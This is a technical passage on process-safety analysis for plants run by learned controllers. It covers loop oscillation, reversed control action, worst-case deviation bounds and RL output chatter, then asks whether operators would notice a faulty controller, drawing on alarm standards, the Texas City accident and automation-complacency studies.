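A loop can cycle because the controller corrects too strongly for the delay. Suppose a change in a steam valve takes ten minutes to reach the temperature sensor, and for each degree of error the controller adds or removes enough steam to shift the temperature by $L$ degrees the other way. In this simplified loop, the error is multiplied by $-L$ every ten minutes. If $L$ is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees becomes −4, then 2, then −1, and dies out. If $L$ is 1.25, it becomes −10, then 12.5, then −15.6, and keeps growing until the valve swings between its limits.

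A control loop can become unstable without any change to the controller, because a plant running at low throughput often responds more slowly and more strongly than it did when the engineer tuned the loop. *MORE FLOW!!* (Evans, Gazeaud and Gill, 2015) warns that instability may be more prominent at low throughput than in normal operation.

A sticking valve is another cause. The stem stays put while the controller's integral term builds up, then jumps too far, and the same thing happens in the other direction. Evans and colleagues describe a plant where a valve began to stick after a change of packing, the seal around the stem. The cycles lasted hours, so the operators did not realise that feedback was causing them, and the plant suffered serious damage. (The plant is anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than an investigation report.)

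Interaction between loops can be surprisingly strong. On the distillation column that Skogestad and colleagues modelled, an extra unit of reflux raises the light component in the top product by 0.878 units if the boilup stays fixed. If a second loop adjusts the boilup to hold the bottom product steady, it adds 0.987 units of vapour for each unit of reflux, and the top product rises by only

$$0.878 - 0.864 \times 0.987 \approx 0.025.$$

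The reflux now has 35 times less effect. An engineer who tunes the top loop while the bottom loop is running will choose a gain to suit the smaller figure. When an operator later puts the bottom loop in manual, that gain may be far too high, and the top loop may start to swing. (The 35 applies to the steady state. Over short times the loops affect each other less.)

A neural controller that moves both valves could have the same problem when one of them sticks. MPC software can recalculate its moves for the remaining valve once a signal shows that the other is unavailable. A network can adapt only if its inputs show that the valve is stuck and its training included such cases. A valve that the worksheet lists as "frozen" could therefore cause the other to cycle.

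### How a loop comes to push the wrong way

Control Global's *How valve failure modes interact with controller actions and process loads* divides a loop into the process, the valve and the controller. Each is either direct acting, meaning its output moves the same way as its input, or reverse acting. The loop corrects errors only if an odd number of the three are reverse acting, so reversing the action of any one makes the loop reinforce errors.

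LANL gives the example of a heat exchanger whose temperature controller has to be reverse acting. With steam, it needs a valve that air pressure opens, and with refrigerant, one that air pressure closes. If someone replaces the refrigerant valve with the other type, a rise in temperature will shut off the cooling, even though the controller's settings have not changed.

Crossed signals can cause action in the wrong direction even when every controller has the right setting. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires to the outlet valves of two tanks. When the level in tank A rises, its controller opens tank B's outlet. Tank B starts to empty, so its controller shuts tank A's outlet, and tank A fills faster. Tank A eventually overflows and tank B runs dry.

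In some processes, the effect of opening a valve can reverse. In a furnace with plenty of air, adding fuel produces more heat. Once the fuel has used up all the air, adding more cools the furnace, because the extra fuel absorbs heat without burning. A temperature controller then adds still more fuel, and the furnace fills with a mixture that can explode if air gets in. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar reversal at Chernobyl, where the control rods absorbed neutrons to slow the reaction, but their graphite tips sped it up as they entered the reactor.

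With a learned controller, the reversal can be inside the network. For example, at a level of 30 and a temperature above 70, the toy network opens the steam valve by 0.25 points for each point the temperature rises. If each point of steam raises the temperature by 2 points, the loop doubles the effect of any disturbance but still settles. If each point of steam raises the temperature by more than 4 points, the temperature reading runs to the top of its range, with the steam valve only 17.5% open.

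Training can also teach a network to act in the wrong direction from the start. The simulator in *From Data to Valves* had learned to associate open chilled-water valves with hot rooms, so it would have rewarded a policy for closing the valve to cool a room.

For one valve, the any-output assumption usually covers reversed action, because the valve moves towards one end of its range and stays there. The frequency is less certain, because a reversed setting takes effect at the first disturbance after someone makes the mistake, rather than through a random failure that occurs once in ten years. Engineers normally find the mistake during commissioning, but a reversal that appears only when the level is low and the temperature is high could stay hidden for years.

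### What the worksheets record

The NSW Department of Planning's guide lists guidewords for each parameter: high, low, zero and reverse for flow; high, low and empty for level; and high and low for pressure and temperature. None describes a value that oscillates. Its specimen worksheet, for a kerosene recovery unit, lists causes such as "flow controller fault" and "level controller fault". A team could include cycling under either, but nothing prompts it to.

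The guide covers reversed action better. It explains "reverse" as reverse flow or reaction, and its example is injecting acid instead of alkali in pH control, which is what a reversed pH controller would do. The specimen also has a row in which the team found that a working controller would make an upset worse. When a pump stops circulating hot oil between a furnace and the column, the column cools, its temperature controller increases the gas flow, and the furnace overheats.

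HAZOP's origins help explain why it has no guideword for cycling. According to Crawley, ICI intended the method for the steady state of large continuous plants, and reviewers of the 2015 third edition of the best-practice guide still wanted more attention to process dynamics. In the same year, Evans and colleagues proposed extra prompts on response times and tuning, positive feedback, and the highest and lowest flows in both steady and transient conditions.

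Their proposal came from a HAZOP of a plant that wanted to raise its throughput by 10%. The team first assumed a steady flow, but the flow already varied by 15% either way in less than an hour. In another of their examples, the flow averages 25 tonnes an hour and peaks at 32.2. If the average rises to 30 and the swings grow in proportion, the peak will be 38.6, so the team needs to check the equipment at that flow rather than at 30.

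A team can fit most of these causes into an ordinary worksheet:

| Cause | What the valves do | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much gain or delay | Swing, perhaps as far as their limits | "More" and "less" flow, especially at low throughput |
| Sticking valve | Jumps back and forth, sometimes over hours | The same rows, with the valve as the cause |
| Interacting loops | Swing together | The global node, with one loop in manual |
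| Controller or valve action reversed | Moves to one end | Start-up and return from maintenance |
| Crossed signals | Two valves move to the wrong ends | The same |
| Process effect changes direction | Moves the wrong way during an upset | The row for that upset |

In a plant that is already running, operators can supply some of the answers. AIChE recommends looking first for loops that are always in manual, because operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly.

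### A turbine that kept opening and shutting its valves

The best-documented incident occurred at a power station in Florida. It is described in *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a report by NERC, the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's grid. One of the station's steam turbines had a control that compared the steam power going in with the electrical power coming out. The control was meant to shut the steam valves if the electrical load suddenly disappeared, because the turbine could then spin dangerously fast.

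On 11 January 2019, a bad connection in a voltage measurement made the electrical output appear much lower than it was, so the control shut the valves. Both powers fell towards zero, so they matched again, and the valves reopened when a timer ran out. The mismatch came back at once. This cycle took about four seconds and repeated about 270 times over 18 minutes, until the plant's superintendent decided to trip the turbine.

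The turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts. The eastern grid has a natural oscillation of nearly the same period, and the disturbance spread across the whole grid, with power swings of about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. A HAZOP row for "valves shut" would have described the loss of one generator, which grid operators plan for, and "valves open" is normal operation. Neither row would have suggested that alternating between the two could disturb the entire eastern grid.

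Redundancy did not help because all three instruments that calculated the power, two of which had to agree, used the same faulty voltage signal. NERC recommends that such controls have no single point of failure, that designers avoid reset timers with periods close to those of the grid's natural oscillations, and that they consider tripping the turbine if the condition persists. The natural oscillation was well damped, which limited the harm, and the event did not fall into any of NERC's formal categories.

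Stopping an oscillation can also cause problems. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, found that grid operators damped earlier oscillations, but their measures raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because voltage was too low during the oscillations. Reconnecting them by hand took too long. Generators then disconnected one after another because of high voltage. The panel found that the oscillations were one of many interacting causes.

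### When a moving valve is worse than a stuck one

For a linear process, where doubling the input doubles the response, engineers can calculate how much harm a moving valve could do. Let $u(t)$ be the controller's output, measured from its normal value, and let $g(t)$ be the impulse response, meaning the effect at time $t$ of a brief unit pulse in the output at time zero. The deviation $y$ adds up the effects of everything the controller has done:

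$$y(t) = \int_0^t g(\tau)\,u(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If the output never moves more than $U$ from normal, then

$$|y(t)| \le U\int_0^\infty |g(\tau)|\,d\tau.$$

To get as close as possible to this limit, the controller output has to be at $+U$ wherever $g$ is positive and $-U$ wherever $g$ is negative. The worst output therefore goes to one of these values and stays there if $g$ never changes sign, and alternates between them if it does.

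A second-order process with unit gain is the simplest one that can do both. Its behaviour depends on the damping $\zeta$, which describes how quickly swings die away. If the process starts at rest and the output jumps to 1 and sticks, $y$ rises to $1+M$ before it falls back and settles at 1, where the overshoot is

$$M = \exp\left(\frac{-\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

Each later swing is $M$ times the size of the one before. So $y$ first rises by $1+M$, then falls by $M(1+M)$, then rises by $M^2(1+M)$, and so on. The integral of $|g|$ is the total distance travelled up and down:

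$$(1+M)(1+M+M^2+\dots) = \frac{1+M}{1-M}.$$

| Damping | Peak with the output stuck at 1 | Worst case with the output alternating between 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 6.39 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

For example, a process with a damping ratio of 0.1 might normally run at 10 bar in a vessel built for 12.5 bar. If the valve sticks at either limit, the steady pressure changes by 1 bar and the peak is no higher than 11.7 bar, so a team could reasonably decide that the vessel needs no trip. But if the valve goes to one limit for half a natural cycle and then to the other, the pressure reaches 13 bar at the end of the first full cycle. If the valve keeps alternating, the peaks approach 16.4 bar.

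This pattern can happen by accident, because it only requires the valve to open fully whenever the pressure is rising and shut whenever it is falling. A controller with its derivative action reversed and its gain too high does roughly that. It needs no information about the natural period, because the pressure's movement sets the timing.

The convention is safe for sluggish processes. The temperature of a large stirred tank rises steadily to its new value after a change in heating, and no sequence of controller outputs can raise it further than holding the steam valve fully open. The filling vessel in the earlier proof is similar. For resonant processes, the deviation can be several times larger than the convention predicts. The convention can also underestimate the deviation for a process that first responds in the wrong direction. If a temperature falls by 0.3 before rising to 1, it moves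 a total of 1.6, so the worst-case deviation is 1.6 times the deviation caused by a stuck output.

Most tanks and heaters are sluggish on their own, but a PID loop can make them resonant. One traditional tuning rule aims to make each peak a quarter of the previous one on the same side, which makes $M$ one half. A stuck setpoint then gives a peak of 1.5, and an alternating setpoint can give a peak as high as 3. So a learned controller that writes setpoints to such loops can drive a resonant process even when the equipment itself is not resonant.

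The calculation needs only a step test on a simulator. The engineer changes one output, records the response and adds up all the rises and falls. It doesn't apply to large swings in strongly nonlinear processes. The propylene glycol reactor that Danko and colleagues simulated could keep oscillating after a single small change in feed.

A high-pressure trip also protects against oscillation, if it is fast enough, because it responds to the pressure regardless of what the valve is doing. But a team that considers only the valve stuck open and stuck closed may find both acceptable and decide not to fit a trip.

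### Fatigue, surge and repeated trips

Oscillation can cause harm even if no single swing is large. Metal that survives a high pressure once may crack after many cycles. A hypothetical vessel designed for 10,000 pressure cycles would last for decades if operators shut the plant down once a week, but it would reach its limit in 69 days if a control loop put it through a full cycle every ten minutes.

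A compressor can surge if the flow through it drops too low, even briefly. During a surge, gas repeatedly rushes backwards and can damage the machine. If the flow averages 10% above the surge limit but swings 15% either side of that average, it falls to about 94% of the limit in every cycle, even though the average looks safe.

Repeated trips also undermine the LOPA calculation. Suppose a control loop fails once in ten years, and the trip that protects against it fails on one demand in 100. The worksheet then gives one accident in 1,000 years. Suppose instead that the loop cycles and demands the trip every week. If engineers test the trip once a year, failure on one demand in 100 corresponds to about one breakdown in 50 years. With weekly demands, nearly every breakdown leads to an accident before the next test, so the accident also happens about once in 50 years, 20 times as often as the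 worksheet indicates. Multiplying the weekly demand rate by the trip's failure probability would overstate the risk, giving an accident about every two years.

People may also disable protection that keeps interrupting them. Evans and colleagues describe a drum installed to absorb surges of propane. The surges came more often than expected, and the operator isolated the high-level alarm.

### Learned controllers that chatter

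Reinforcement learning itself tends to produce controllers whose outputs fluctuate. During training, many algorithms estimate how good each action would be. Devarakonda and colleagues explain that these estimates can contain random false peaks, and that the policy quickly learns to choose the actions at those peaks. Nearly identical readings may then lead to quite different outputs, so ordinary sensor noise is enough to make the valve jump between them. One algorithm, TD3, reduces the problem by adding noise to the actions when it calculates its estimates, which smooths out the peaks.

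Most measurements of chatter come from robots. *Athena-WBC* (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot with and without penalties for jerky movement. Without the penalties, the robot followed its target movements more successfully, but its action rate, a measure of how much the outputs vary, rose from 0.54 to 1.46. The high-frequency part of the outputs was larger in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. A smoothing method added later in training brought the action rate down only to 0.85.

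This trade-off gives designers a reason to accept some chatter. The figures do not apply to a plant, because a robot joint moves much faster than a control valve.

The usual remedy for oscillation is to penalize changes in output during training. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) subtracts an amount proportional to each change from the score. *HOFLON* (2025), which covers switching products on a simulated paper machine, penalizes the sum of the squared changes in four outputs. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) increases the penalty gradually, so that the network learns the task before it learns to act smoothly. In simulations and on real equipment, this greatly reduced oscillation without worsening performance.

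These penalties target fast chatter, which wears out valves, and have much less effect on slow swings. If a controller acts once a minute and the penalty is squared, a valve that jitters one point either side of its normal position every minute incurs about seven times the penalty of one that swings smoothly by 20 points either way over two hours. If the plant has a natural period of two hours, the slow swing is far more dangerous. A team should therefore ask for tests at the plant's own natural periods as well as a general measure of smoothness.

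Filters and rate limits act on the output after the network has calculated it. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) warns that filtering significantly weakens the response to disturbances. A rate limit of $R$ points a minute keeps a swing with a period of $T$ minutes within $RT/4$ points of its centre. The hotel system's limit of 10 points every five minutes therefore allows a 20-minute cycle to move the valve only 10 points either way, but allows a 100-minute cycle to move it across its whole range. Filters and rate limits also delay the valve, and delay is one cause of cycling in a control loop.

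Other designs keep a conventional controller in the loop. In the reactor study by Zhuo and colleagues, the network calculates a target relationship between the valve opening and the temperatures, and a PI controller maintains it. They report smoother control than with their baseline method, although they did not penalize movement. But their score mostly reflects the end of each run, since an error halfway through counts only about 8% as much as one at the end. The score therefore did little to discourage swings early in a disturbance.

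A stability guarantee would be stronger than any of these. Braniff and Tian built a network that exactly copies an MPC controller, so it starts with that controller's guarantee. They add trainable units in two groups with equal and opposite weights, so the groups cancel each other until training changes the weights. But the guarantee covers a linear model of the plant, and once training starts they claim only "heuristic confidence" that the network will do no worse than the original controller.

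The integral of $|g|$ gives another test, for a network with one reading and one output. If the output never changes by more than $\gamma$ for each unit change in the reading, and

$$\gamma\int_0^\infty |g(\tau)|\,d\tau < 1,$$

disturbances can't build up around the loop, whichever way the network responds. For the process with damping 0.1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.16. This is very strict, and an ordinary PID loop would fail because its integral term keeps adding to the output for as long as an error lasts. An engineer could apply it to a network that only makes small corrections to a conventional controller, with $g$ measured while that controller is running.

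If prevention fails, software can return control of the valve to the old controller, but the switching must also be kept from cycling. In the hotel system, the software switches away from the learned policy when its measured rate of violations reaches 0.60. It reinstates the policy once at least five hours have passed and the predicted rate is below 0.40, unless an operator reinstates it sooner. With a single threshold and no waiting time, the two controllers could keep replacing each other, and each change could disturb the building again.

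## Will the operator notice that the controller is wrong?

Software can return a valve to its old controller only if something shows that the new one is wrong. On many worksheets, the team relies on a person to notice. Three of the five control loop failures on Feltoe's debutaniser depended on an operator noticing them, even though he pointed out that an operator can't see a transmitter fault while the reading stays at its setpoint. With a learned controller, several valve positions may each look normal but be wrong in combination.

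### What the worksheet credits

A HAZOP team can write "operator observation" in the safeguards column without saying what the operator would see, or when. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, gives more careful examples from a study of storage spheres. Where liquid might go to the wrong sphere, the team credited the high-level alarm, because operators use it to choose which sphere to fill. Where the cause was an operator failing to switch away from a nearly empty sphere, the team gave the low-level alarm no credit, because a missed level reading was already part of the cause. A second alarm, from the shutdown system's own transmitter, might count because it gave operators more than 60 minutes to act, but the site first had to write a response guide and have every operator practise once a year.

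LOPA sets explicit conditions for relying on the operator. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course by Kenexis, lets the analyst credit the operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. There must be an alarm, "not just an indication" on a screen, and it must sound where someone is always present. The alarm can't use equipment from the loop that failed. The operator needs a procedure, training and about 20 minutes to respond, and the analyst can take the credit only once.

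HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts everything from the sensor to the valve the operator uses as part of the safeguard. If a company claims a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten, all of this becomes a safety instrumented system. So if a neural network is holding the feed valve open, the operator needs a reliable way to take control of that valve, or a different valve to close.

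Three documents set out general practice for alarms. The international standard, IEC 62682, is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and it covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system. The American standard, ISA-18.2, is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which ISA planned to start revising in 2022. The British guide, EEMUA 191, is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition. HSE cites EEMUA 191 as requiring that alarms with a safety role be independent of the control system and have a written response that is simple, obvious and "invariant" (the same every time).

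### Whether there is enough time

Bridges adds up the time the operator needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. The total should normally be at most half the time available before the accident becomes unavoidable. He allows five minutes for the decision if the signal is clear and the process simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause on a complex unit. In both cases, the operator needs a troubleshooting guide.

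Suppose an independent alarm sounds when the drum with two valves has 6 cubic metres of space left. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm and two to shut the feed. Deciding what to do takes another 5 minutes if the decision is simple or 10 if it requires a diagnosis, so the whole response takes 8 or 13 minutes.

| What goes wrong | Time from alarm until full | Time allowed | 8-minute response | 13-minute response |
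|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed valve opens fully | 36 minutes | 18 minutes | In time | In time |
| Draw valve shuts | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Both | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | Too late | Too late |

If one controller can move both valves, the alarm does not count as a safeguard against the joint failure, even though the alarm and the operator have not changed.

The other rows show that the operator doesn't always have to notice that the controller is wrong. Shutting the feed is the right response to a high level whether the fault is in a transmitter, a valve or a network, so a good level alarm can let the operator respond correctly without diagnosing the fault.

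The overcooled polymer reactor is harder for the operator to handle. The usual response to a low temperature is to reduce the cooling, but if unreacted monomer has built up, this could start the runaway. The operator has to know why the reactor is cold before adjusting the cooling. Bridges gives no LOPA credit where the operator must diagnose a novel fault, and deciding whether the network is behaving properly would usually require such a diagnosis.

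### What the operator sees

Some failures are much easier to see than others:

| Failure | What the screen shows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve at its stop | Output at 0 or 100%, with the measurement moving away from its setpoint | An ordinary alarm, if its transmitter works |
| Frozen reading | A flat line without the usual small fluctuations | A check for signals that have stopped changing |
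| Steady but wrong reading | A normal value, perhaps exactly on setpoint | A second instrument, or a comparison of flows in and out |
| Several plausible but wrong outputs | Valves and readings within their usual ranges | A check on the whole unit, using other sensors |

When the toy network's level reading stuck, both valve positions still matched the reading. The clue was that more liquid was leaving the vessel than entering it while the reading stayed the same.

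Software could calculate this balance continuously. Suppose the flow into and out of the drum is 20 cubic metres an hour and each flow meter may be wrong by 1%. The calculated contents could then drift by up to 0.4 cubic metres an hour. That error is small compared with a fault that adds 10 cubic metres an hour, but after a day it could reach nearly 10 cubic metres, which is all the free space in the drum. The balance would therefore show a sudden fault but could easily miss a slow one, unless someone regularly corrected it against a reliable level measurement.

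### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The tower overfilled, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated, and CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) sets the readings beside the true levels:

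| Time | Reading | Level the reading indicated | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Over those 108 minutes, the liquid level rose by the transmitter's full span about every six minutes, while the reading slowly fell. At 1:14 p.m. liquid flowed out of the top of the tower, and at 1:20 p.m. the vapour cloud exploded.

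The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed the reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all day, which was normal because crews often overfilled the tower during start-up to avoid running it dry. A second, independent alarm failed to sound at about 78%, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Technicians had begun checking the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor stopped them because there was no time.

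At Texas City, liquid had entered the tower for over three hours without any leaving. The control system showed the two flows on different screens and didn't calculate the balance between them. The CSB found the same problems in the 1994 explosions at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, after which the HSE recommended overview screens and, where appropriate, summaries of the material balance. The Texas City operator was also responsible for two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

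The operator was working the outlet valve by hand and had closed it, so no controller failed in this accident. Automatic control might have prevented the explosion. The start-up procedure called for a level of 50%, and the reading never fell below 78% before the tower overflowed, so a level controller would have kept opening the outlet despite the faulty transmitter.

The accident shows that people can believe a wrong reading for a long time if it moves as they expect. It also shows that independent wiring isn't enough to justify crediting an alarm. The second alarm was independent of the transmitter, but nobody had confirmed that it worked, and operations staff didn't know the level at which it should sound.

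### What changes with a learned controller

An operator who has watched a PID loop for years knows roughly where its valve should be. A network that responds to twenty readings may correctly move the valve to an unusual position, so the operator can't easily tell when such a position is a mistake.

Frequent movement can also hide a drift. Suppose a network moves a valve every five minutes, normally within 10 points of 50%, and a fault shifts the average by one point a day. The valve may not leave its usual range for ten days. Software can find the drift sooner. If the positions vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each is independent of the last, the average of a day's 288 positions varies by only

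$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{288}} \approx 0.3 \text{ points.}$$

A change of one or two points would then stand out within a couple of days. Real valve positions are not independent, so the average would be less precise, but still easier to judge than a constantly moving line.

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can't compensate any further. Suppose a reactor gives off 1,000 kW and its cooling can remove 2,500 kW with the valve fully open. If cooling is proportional to opening, the valve sits at 40%. Deposits in the heat exchanger then gradually reduce the maximum cooling to 1,000 kW. A PID loop would hold the temperature by opening the valve to 100%, which an operator could see. A network that also controls the feed might cut it until the reaction gives off only 700 kW, and hold the cooling valve at 70%. The temperature is still correct and neither valve is at its limit,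 but the spare cooling has fallen from 1,500 kW to 300 kW. Reducing the feed may be the right response, and someone may notice the lost production, but a temperature alarm won't sound until the remaining 300 kW is gone.

At that point the operator may have to take over with little recent practice, because a controller like the one on the ENEOS column makes the adjustments operators used to make by hand. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) calls this one of the "ironies of automation", a phrase from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper. Operators still have to handle unfamiliar upsets, often at short notice.

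Bridges has a formula that gives some idea of the effect. Leaving out a term that is negligible for rare tasks, the chance that an operator fails to respond correctly is

$$P = 0.0008\,k\left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6},$$

where $n$ is the number of times a year that the operator practises or performs the response, and $k$ allows for conditions such as fatigue and poor communication. In his example $k$ is 6. Two practices a year then give a failure probability of about 0.09, which just qualifies for the tenfold credit. One practice a year gives 0.13, which does not, and one in ten years gives about 0.5. The last figure stretches the formula a long way, and the method is a set of rough multipliers adapted from the nuclear industry. Still, an operator who last controlled the column by hand several years ago shouldn't get the same credit as one who did it yesterday.

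### Experiments on noticing automation faults

In the 1993 paper *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. For some people, the system caught the same proportion of malfunctions throughout. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Those whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

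*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews the research and reports that both experts and novices become complacent about automation. Complacency is more likely when the automation is very reliable, particularly if nothing explains its behaviour. One study in the review found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

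Explanations don't necessarily help operators notice bad advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, roughly 190 people decided whether to follow automated advice. People with a more transparent display accepted good advice 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those with a less transparent one, but transparency had no overall effect on how often people rejected bad advice. Among people with the more transparent display, those using the more reliable automation rejected bad advice less often.

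These participants were not running a chemical plant, and their simulator sessions lasted minutes, whereas a process operator may watch the same controller for years. More time could help the operator learn how the controller usually behaves, or it could make complacency worse. The experiments still show that a good safety record is a poor reason to assume that people will notice the next failure.

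Evidence from process incidents also suggests that noticing a problem is harder than responding to it. An article by Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) draws on a study of 11 vessel overflows. Most of the operators' failures were in detecting or understanding the problem. Operators much less often knew what to do and then did something else, such as turning the wrong valve.

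### Better displays and a second controller

There is some direct evidence that better displays help operators. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* describes a comparison in which two groups of plant operators handled simulated upsets, one with a good traditional display and the other with a display designed to help people understand changing conditions. The second group took 10.6 minutes and the first took 18.1, a difference of 41%, according to PTQ (2025). Each group used the kind of display it had at work, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. The result concerns plant upsets in general, not learned controllers.

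For a learned controller, a display could show the normal range for each valve's position. If the software calculates this range from the same readings the controller uses, a stuck transmitter will shift both the range and the valve, and the valve will still look normal. To avoid this, the software would need other measurements, such as flows into and out of the vessel.

Engineers can also run a conventional controller in parallel, disconnected from the valves, and set an alarm for when its outputs differ from the network's. This can reveal when the network is responding strangely to correct sensor readings. But a company installs a learned controller because it expects different, better control moves, so many of these differences will be harmless.

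If the network goes wrong once in ten years and the comparison gives one false alarm a month, there will be 120 false alarms for each real one. According to the article in Chemical Engineering Progress, operators stop relying on an alarm system when 25% of its alarms are false. To stay below that share, the comparison could give only one false alarm in 30 years. If the engineers widen the permitted difference to achieve this, the comparison will miss more of the plausible but wrong outputs it was meant to find.

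The hotel system's shadow mode is parallel running with the roles reversed. It is useful for testing, but it doesn't show that an operator would later notice a dangerous disagreement among many harmless ones.

### Automatic fallback and staged trials

False alarms do less harm if they trigger an automatic switch to the conventional controller. An unnecessary switch each month may waste some energy, but the software will still switch when it needs to. But the conventional controller must be able to run the plant and must not be affected by the same fault. In the toy network example, where the level transmitter is stuck, switching to two PID loops would correct the steam but leave the outlet too far open.

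Another possibility is to move the plant to a safe intermediate state instead of tripping it. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* attributes a plant-wide version, called safe parking, to Gandhi and Mhaskar (2009). It notes that such methods depend on faults and switching rules specified in advance, so they are weakest against unexpected failures.

Researchers are also testing AI in the operator's role. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model responds to faults such as pump trips and lost cooling on a simulated reactor and distillation column. It can change permitted targets and start equipment, but it can't override the protective system. A model like this doesn't get tired, and engineers can test it on thousands of simulated faults. It would still need readings independent of the controller it supervises. The separate protective system limits the harm if the model and the controller are both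 wrong.

Staged trials like the one at ENEOS, where the controller began by only making recommendations, give people time to learn how it behaves. The later record supports them as a way to introduce a controller that works well. But the complacency experiments suggest that operators who see months of good recommendations may accept the next one too readily. Operators should therefore also train on a simulator with networks that engineers have deliberately made faulty, without being told when the fault will occur.

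Such drills can also test the claimed failure probability. A site needs about 29 drills without a failure to support the tenfold credit at 95% confidence, by the earlier formula for clean runs. Twenty operators who each do one drill a year would take about a year and a half to complete them. Bridges describes a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response. Testing every operator on every alarm there takes 2,600 drills, which is a good reason to credit fewer alarms.

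### When to withhold the credit

For the drum, a LOPA analyst could treat the possible entries as follows:

| Safeguard on the worksheet | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the valve positions | None | No alarm and no defined response |
| High-level alarm from the transmitter the network uses | None if that transmitter could be the cause | The same fault can silence the alarm |
| Alarm when the network and a parallel PID controller disagree | None if the operator must decide which is right | Novel diagnosis, and both may use the same wrong reading |
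| Independent high-level alarm, with a separate feed valve, 18 minutes allowed and regular drills | Up to tenfold | The operator shuts the feed whatever the cause |
| The same alarm when both valves can go wrong and only 6 minutes are allowed | None | Too little time, so the drum needs an automatic trip |

If the company replaces the network with a retrained one every night, an operator's knowledge of how it normally behaves may be out of date by morning, which weakens any safeguard that depends on recognising odd behaviour. The independent level alarm is unaffected, as long as the new network can't fill the drum faster than the old one.
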